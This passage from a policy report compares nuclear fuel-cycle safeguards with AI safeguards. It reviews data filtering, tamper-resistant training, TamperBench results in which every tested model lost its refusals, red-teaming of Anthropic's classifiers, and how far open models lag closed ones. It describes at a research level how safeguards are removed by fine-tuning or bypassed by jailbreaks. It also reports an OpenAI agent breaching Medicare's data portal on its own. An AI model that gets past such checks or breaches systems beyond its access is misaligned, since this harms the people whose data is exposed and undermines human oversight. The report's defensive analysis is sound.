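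### Finer filters, and knowledge that is hard to separate

A filter that throws out whole documents also loses a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the unwanted words and phrases from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models that small are too weak to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a similar problem because the subjects overlap.

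The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The fraction was about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical examination questions. It also lost a little ability in biology, but none elsewhere. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

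Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing originally used to train them. Filtering still resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. At the largest size, restoring performance on medical text took 13 times as much text for a model trained without the medical tokens as for one treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

In the same comparison, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, also tested a document filter but found a tenfold advantage. The studies differed in model size, the subject removed and the unlearning methods used for comparison. Rathi and Radford also measured how long it took to catch up completely with an unfiltered model. Developers therefore cannot count on a tenfold advantage with another model or subject.

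Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical tokens removed were better at refusing medical questions, though one might expect ignorance of a subject to make them worse at it. After refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary requests. A model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models had probably learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough for refusing a whole subject but not for separating its dangerous parts from its harmless ones.

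Filtering training data works less well against unwanted behaviour than against knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to push into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with anything takes no precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also been less durable for some narrow scientific topics, and that a version OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so they are not independent judges of the method, but here they are reporting its failures.

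Computer security may be the hardest case. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require finding it, which takes much the same skills, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses. Filtering out everything useful to an attacker would probably also make the model bad at ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

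### Training weights to resist change

In 2024 researchers had high hopes of making the weights themselves resist tampering. Among the best-known methods were RepNoise, which pushes the internal traces of harmful answers towards random noise, and TAR, which rehearses an attack during training. Many methods of the second kind fit a formula given by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*:

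L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts to make L as small as possible. L_align is large when the model answers harmful requests or is bad at ordinary tasks. θ′ is what the weights become after a short simulated attack. In most versions, the penalty R is large if the attacked model has become harmful, but in "self-destruction" versions it is large if the attacked model is still useful. The developer uses λ to set how much surviving an attack matters compared with the model's behaviour on release.

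The weak point is the simulated attack, which has to be short because the developer repeats it many times during training. An attacker who has the weights can attack for longer, and the developer can no longer respond.

Independent tests soon gave worse results than the inventors had reported. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that modest changes to the test conditions overturned the original conclusions about RepNoise and TAR. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review by Casper and others, which found that papers proposing a defence often claimed it resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while tests by outsiders found that the best resisted several hundred. This gap is not necessarily anyone's fault, since each group had chosen its own attacks and measures, but it made the published figures almost useless for comparing defences.

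*TamperBench* was designed to compare models' resistance to tampering under the same conditions. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened by different methods, including TAR and circuit breaking. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials of each, and scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully compliant and useful). They counted only trials in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because a harmful model that can no longer reason well poses little threat.

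None of the 21 models kept its safeguards. The worst result for every model, including the hardened ones, was above 0.74. The standard is strict, since a model failed if one trial in hundreds succeeded, but it is reasonable for open weights because an attacker can also try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. The benchmark mainly tests refusals, so it does not contradict the better results for data filtering.

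Zloczower and colleagues asked how long the defences last. They surveyed fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025, and tested six on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each combination of defence and model at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than on release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On one model, at the fastest speed, the defences delayed the harm but hardly reduced it, and all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

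There were exceptions. One method, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on only one of the four models. In several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is the aim of a self-destruction defence. Zloczower and colleagues deliberately kept the attack simple, so a more determined attacker might have done better in these cases too. They also left TAR out of the six methods, although *TamperBench* had already covered it.

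### Releasing a model on the assumption that safeguards will fail

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the model's safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous it would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The copies still did worse than o3, one of the company's hosted models, which was itself below the level OpenAI calls "High" risk. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached that level.

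This is more honest than relying on refusals that users can remove, and OpenAI has better training methods than most attackers would have. But OpenAI was judging its own product. The result was also that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, which does not help a developer whose next model is capable enough.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly raise the level of biological capability available in open-weight models. The comparison is fair for one release, but if every developer makes it, each can accurately describe its model as a small advance on the last one while the total advance over several years is large.

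### Classifiers around hosted models

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can put a classifier between the model and the customer. Anthropic trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the constitution, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It needed 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic, or about one exchange in 260, which would affect many customers of a service with millions of users.

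*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic improved the first version of its classifiers. An "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the question that prompted it, while the model is still writing. This was more robust but used about 50 per cent more computation than the first version. The team then added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check. In the final system, a "linear probe" does the screening by applying a simple formula to numbers the main model has already computed in producing its answer. This system used one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, in which it did not block anyone, it flagged only 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or about one in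 2,000.

Anthropic paid people to try to bypass these systems. Each tester had eight questions about such weapons. The company counted a "high-risk" failure when a method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
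| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The failure counts are small. At the first version's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, so finding only two could easily be luck. The two-stage system had five failures when about eleven were expected, which is better evidence of an improvement, although Anthropic had changed the questions and the payments by then.

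The time that testers needed is perhaps more informative. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the first version, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. Only one method did so with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. No paid tester got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts working outside the payment scheme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

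Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent on a difficult science test, but two of the methods that worked against the first version cut that to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. Someone using these methods would have received much less reliable instructions, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

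Rathi and Radford are more sceptical about hosted defences in general, and write that they fall to "cheap-to-find jailbreaks" (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards). That is hard to reconcile with the hours Anthropic's testers spent. Rathi and Radford's examples date from 2025, before Anthropic published the newer system, and a method that is easy for a specialist to find may be out of reach for most people. Anthropic's figures, however, come from the company that sells the product, and they cover only one subject. A classifier for weapons questions can be strict because few customers have a good reason to ask them. Computer security would be harder because so many legitimate requests look suspicious.

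The classifier results depend on Anthropic keeping the weights. A developer could publish its classifiers along with an open model, which would help companies that want to run the model responsibly, but anyone else could leave them out. A developer that keeps the weights can also repair a classifier after it fails, as Anthropic did between versions. Keeping the weights is not always enough, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid service. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing that fine-tuning can remove safeguards used such services.

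### How far open models are behind

Safeguards on hosted models limit misuse of a given level of ability only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has reached it. How long that takes is therefore a fair measure of how long the safeguards delay misuse.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. That gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at about three months.

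The delay is longer for computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The best open model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In one simulated 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

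Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, that puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. This does not necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The gap also varies a good deal with what is being measured. On a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months.

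AISI's counterpart in the American government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made a less alarming assessment of the same model. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in computer security when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two assessments are compatible because closed models had improved so quickly in the first half of 2026 that a few months' delay could mean a large difference in ability. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the jumps it had seen in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

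Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, then overtook GLM-5.2. A joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, found that Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber work, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with that work. AISI had found similarly weak safeguards in the open models it tested in July, whose occasional refusals barely slowed the testers.

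The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a network simulation cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The estimated cost was $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek did not get as far. AISI treats the delay as time to prepare, when network defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards.

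## How far the verdict carries over from fuel cycles to AI models

People who write about AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, using the Manhattan Project, the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, arms-control treaties, the IAEA and nuclear liability law. Its account of these works does not mention INFCE, and there seems to be no published work that applies INFCE to AI. The following inference is therefore this report's own, and no specialist has tested it.

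1. Technical measures in the fuel cycle did much against outsiders and little against the owner of a plant, because an owner can undo them.
2. Someone who holds a model's weights is in an owner's position.
3. Protections built into a model should therefore do little against that person, and more against a customer who can only send requests to a hosted copy.

### Whether holding the weights is like owning the plant

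The claim about owners depends on whether the owner can reverse the measure without help, as the conversion of research reactors shows.

Someone who has downloaded an AI model's weights can undo most of its protections. They can fine-tune the model, run it without the developer's classifiers and try again as often as necessary, with nobody watching. In some ways they are freer than a government with a reprocessing plant, which may face on-site inspectors and questions from other governments. Skill is also less of an obstacle. A government needs chemists to run an altered plant, whereas one programmer who removes a model's safeguards can publish the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

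There are several positions between complete outsider and complete owner.

| Position | Can this person change the model? | Who can watch or intervene? | Closest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | No | The developer | Outsider at a guarded plant |
| Customer who fine-tunes a hosted model through a paid service | Partly | The developer | Partner in a shared plant |
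| Anyone with open weights | Yes | Usually nobody | Government that owns a plant and admits no inspectors |
| Thief who has copied closed weights | Yes | Usually nobody | None |

Stealing a model's weights has no good counterpart in the fuel cycle. Someone who steals plutonium still needs a chemical plant, while someone who copies the weights has the whole working product and needs only computers to run it. All the developer's protections around a hosted model therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

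The experiments fit the inference fairly well. Refusal training, unlearning and tamper-resistant training mostly failed against testers who had the weights, while Anthropic's paid testers had to spend many hours on its classifiers. Data filtering lasted longest. It is also the hardest protection for an owner to reverse alone, because doing so requires text that the developer left out.

There is less evidence that protections inside a model work better against customers of a hosted copy than against people who can retrain the model. Anthropic's results mainly concern its classifiers, so they show that hosting helps but not how much the model's own refusals contribute. It must help somewhat that customers can't retrain the model, but they have often got past refusals just by wording their requests cleverly.

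### Individuals and small groups

Much of the worry about AI misuse concerns individuals and small groups, such as criminals and terrorists. INFCE found technical measures powerful against this kind of adversary, so one could object that its verdict should encourage AI developers. A breakable safeguard can still stop someone with little money, time or skill if breaking it takes more of these than that person has.

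For hosted models the objection is largely right. A customer who keeps probing the safeguards may attract the developer's attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suggest in *AI safety is not a model property* that the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted might deter some people. They also think misuse is far easier to identify afterwards. An analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives.

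Open weights remove most of this advantage. The thieves INFCE considered were weak partly because they had few resources and partly because someone else controlled the plant. An individual who downloads a model has that control and needs few resources to use it. Even the longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments needed only hardware that a private person can rent.

A person who downloads a model controls it as an owner does, but still lacks a government's control over everything else an attack requires. Narayanan and Kapoor list what a would-be bioterrorist has to do besides finding information: obtain the raw materials, grow the cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the weapon. Suppliers, laboratories and the police can obstruct these steps regardless of what the model does.

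Someone attacking a computer network faces fewer such obstacles, since they may need little beyond the model, a computer and an internet connection. Losing control of a model's weights therefore probably matters more for computer crime than for biological weapons, at least while laboratory work remains difficult.

### Plutonium and model weights

Nuclear accounting depends on a piece of plutonium being in only one place at a time. If 8 kg leaves a store, an inspector can in principle find the gap. Copying a model leaves the original as it was, so there is no gap to find. There is also no equivalent of the significant quantity, because a single copy can be used to make any number of others. Recovering stolen plutonium ends the danger from that material, but a developer whose weights have leaked can never be sure of having found every copy.

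*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) says that the release of model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. The closest is perhaps a weapon design, which people can also copy and pass on. The paper notes that design information has often not been enough for a country to acquire nuclear weapons. A government with perfect drawings still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Weights are more useful than drawings because they are the finished product, and the computers that run them are on general sale.

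The better nuclear parallel in their paper is between AI chips and uranium enrichment. Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which are hard to make, so governments could regulate them somewhat as they regulate enrichment. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controls on chips do little about a model whose weights are already public. Hatz reports a similar concern in the literature, along with the point that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

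Leaving a capability out of a model by filtering its training data is the closest AI equivalent to removing highly enriched uranium from a research reactor. In both cases the owner lacks an ingredient and cannot make it by adjusting what is left. But a reactor operator who wants highly enriched uranium back has to persuade a government to supply it. Much of the text filtered out of a model's training data is available in published journals, and the model's owner can even put a missing paper into the prompt instead of retraining the model. Filtering should therefore work best where the missing text is scarce or takes an expert to recognise.

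Reactor conversion also went smoothly only where users lost little by it. By that test, filtering suits dangerous virology, which few customers need, much better than computer security. A sufficiently capable model might also infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data, much as a reactor running on low-enriched uranium produces plutonium that was not in its fuel. The filtered models tested so far were too weak to show whether this will happen.

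Alternative routes matter in both fields, but they are faster and harder to detect with AI models. A government that builds a dedicated weapons reactor needs years to do it, and other governments may notice. Someone who finds one AI model's safeguards too strong can download another model the same afternoon, unnoticed. A small group cannot afford to train a leading model, but it doesn't need to if some developer publishes a good one. The least protected model of a given ability therefore largely determines how much protection the safeguards on the others provide.

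For this reason Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to assess a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of nonconsensual intimate images. The first judgment needs reassessing now that open models are only months behind closed ones in computer security. The test also has the same weakness as OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

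### What a model cannot know about its user

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell misuse from ordinary use. If so, even a safeguard that nobody could remove would fail because it could not distinguish misuse, so their argument applies regardless of who controls the weights.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as honest emails often do. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

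Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology, where most of a terrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about the science, and about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. This may be more effective than spreading false information. They cite research that found that true but misleading information on social media was 50 times as influential as false information in increasing vaccine hesitancy.

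Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is "no technical fix to misuse risks", which closely resembles INFCE's verdict, but they base this on missing information rather than on control. Their conclusion therefore applies to hosted models as well as open ones, though the developer of a hosted model can at least collect more information by looking at everything an account has done.

Nuclear inspectors face this problem too, because a centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel and weapons material with the same machines. After Iraq, the IAEA responded by looking at a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is broader. They want most defences placed where the harm would occur. For phishing, those defences include existing email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

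Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to make them. They originally made the same exception for intimate images of adults who had not consented, then withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether somebody has consented. A developer can still train a model to refuse all requests for nude images. This inconveniences some legitimate users, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile, unlike refusing to write emails.

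Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. He considered blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to behave safely is not useless.

Later experiments partly support O'Keefe. The *Deep Ignorance* filters and Anthropic's latest classifier both interfered little with other uses, so some dangerous biology is evidently narrow enough to separate from the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore went too far when they wrote that a model that could not help bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering. But they were asking for certainty that a model could give no help at all, and neither experiment provides that certainty. Someone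 who asks only routine questions about growing cells would probably get answers from both a filtered model and one behind a classifier.

Their essay also gives a practical reason for having outsiders test models. A developer that tests its own model thoroughly may discover that the model can carry out a cyberattack and that the developer has no way to prevent it. The company would then have to admit to knowingly releasing such a model, so it has an incentive to test less thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead the testing, and want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

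### Restricted access and new laws

Restricted access to the strongest models is the closest thing in AI to the nuclear field's institutional measures. OpenAI limits who can use the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released one model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

Britain is making a similar arrangement for biology. The government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, according to the official announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Their contributions include "trusted access" to their models to help researchers detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

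Arrangements of this kind resemble Eurodif, the enrichment company whose partners received fuel while France kept the technology. The supplier can cut off a customer who misbehaves. But the customers depend on the supplier, which was Iran's complaint about Eurodif. A government that dislikes depending on an American company can turn to open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

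Several governments are also making rules for developers. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. In the United States, states have passed their own laws, including California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter for the rest of the country and abroad.

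Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate too. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, companies with the most advanced models would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government had not yet published a draft law or said which models the law would cover.

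The immediate cause was an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal government learned of the breach only in September. The agent seems to have misbehaved without any customer trying to get around a safeguard, so the resulting rules may address accidents more than deliberate misuse.

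Laws like these regulate developers, who are few and easy to identify. They can require a company to test a model before publishing its weights, and could forbid publication. They do much less to constrain the people who download a model afterwards, and nothing to constrain a developer in a country that does not apply them.

### Voluntary agreements

The White House and some of the leading AI companies have released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing AI systems unanswered.

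OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was also discussing an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). FINRA can discipline brokers effectively because American law requires most of them to belong to it and a government agency supervises it, and a purely voluntary body would have neither advantage.

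The "Paris call for AI safety and security", an international declaration of November 2026, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, France and four other countries signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

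Later that month OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The limits would loosen as developers showed that their safeguards had improved. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Nuclear suppliers overcame a similar problem by agreeing on export conditions, but they were governments that could refuse an export licence, and they had no competitors giving away enriched uranium.

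### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued since 2023 that very advanced AI may need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. In October 2026 he described three possible futures to his staff, according to a report by The Information cited in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. He seemed to favour the one with such an agency. Another had a joint laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. In the third, which he called "terrible", one company would gain enough of a lead to shut out everyone else.

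*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear regime and the chemical weapons regime as the strongest precedents for AI rules that governments can verify and enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that inspectors need a treaty to back them, as the NPT backs the IAEA.

The comparison between nuclear and AI governance has many critics. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that it was distorting the debate about regulation. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argued that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*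 (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. The works Hatz reviewed add that the IAEA itself has struggled with enforcement, that AI develops faster than diplomats negotiate, and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers the complaint that software is too intangible to inspect by pointing out that developing a model takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. This is a good answer for the period before a model's release, when inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and check what a company was training. Once the weights are public, inspectors have nothing left to guard, so an agency would also need a say in whether developers publish them.

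Governments would have to consent to all this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the nuclear bargain, in which states accept safeguards in exchange for civilian technology, and notes that states without nuclear weapons have always contested a system that lets five powers keep theirs. Hatz cites a similar warning from the history of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agency that left a few American companies permanently ahead would probably meet the same response.

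An international body for AI would also need something to offer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts a proposal for one that would widen access to AI, and compares it to the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Guaranteed use of a hosted model might satisfy a country that would otherwise want its own. The fuel bank does not require customers to give anything up in return. If the AI body did, it would have to compete with free open models that are only months behind.
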